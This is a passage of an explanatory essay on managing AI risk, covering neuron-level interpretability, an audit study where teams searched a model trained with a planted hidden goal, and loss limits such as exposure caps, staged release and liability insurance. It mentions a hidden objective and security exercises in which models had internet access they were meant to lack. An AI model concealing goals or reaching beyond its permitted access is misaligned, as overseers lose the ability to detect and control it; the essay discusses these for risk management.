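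Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Many researchers have believed that individual neurons, the network's small building blocks, mix unrelated concepts and so make little sense alone. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) likewise reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

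This is encouraging, but it's a long way from predicting behavior. If 90% of neurons were understandable and a decision depended on 20 picked at random, the chance that all 20 were understandable would be only 12%. Even a complete list of what the neurons respond to would be more like the holdings of Lo's second fund than its trading rule. An inspector also needs to know how the neurons combine, including in circumstances that have not come up.

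Inspecting a model's insides can already help to find a specific problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. The test was small, with four teams and one planted goal, and the teams had good reason to suspect there was something to find. An inspector who searches an ordinary model and finds nothing cannot be sure whether the model has no hidden goal or the tools missed one.

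### Limiting the possible loss

When a principal can't tell from the record or an inspection how likely a disaster is, it can still limit the damage. Banks do this partly with capital. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $5 from shareholders and $95 of debt fails if the loans lose 6% of their value, but it would survive the same loss with $10 from shareholders. If shareholders want a return of 10% and lenders want 4%, the extra $5 of capital costs 30 cents a year. The real cost is probably lower, because shareholders should accept a smaller return from a safer bank.

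Capital requirements would protect much less against AI accidents. No developer could hold enough capital to pay for an accident that cost the world trillions of dollars, and money cannot undo deaths. A requirement could still make developers more careful, since they would have more of their own money to lose, but it would also make it harder for small companies to compete.

A cap on exposure limits losses even if nobody understands the risk. A $10 billion limit on UBS's super-senior slices would have cut its loss on them by four-fifths, to about $4.3 billion. UBS would have given up about $80 million a year in income, plus some fees. The equivalent for an AI agent is a limit on what it can reach. OpenAI, for example, decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. Such limits make an agent less useful, and they work only if they hold. In the security exercises at Anthropic,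 the models had internet access even though they were supposed to have none.

Staged release means giving a new model to a small share of users first. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000. A release to 100 million people would harm about 1,000 of them, while a first stage of one million would harm about ten and give the developer a chance to stop. If the fault harms only one user in ten million, there is about a 90% chance that the first stage won't reveal it. Staging also makes everyone else wait for a product that is probably fine, and it doesn't protect against a model that does damage inside the company before release. Anthropic is trying a limited version of staging in its own research, by waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

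Liability insurance would make developers pay in advance for the harm they might do to others. An insurer that stood to lose billions would have a strong reason to inspect developers, and could charge careless ones more. But the insurer, like earthquake insurers in California, would have no history of catastrophic claims to base its prices on. Many customers use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

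The American nuclear industry has faced a similar problem since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators share the bill, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each of them a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The operators owe nothing beyond that limit, so victims or taxpayers would bear any remaining cost.
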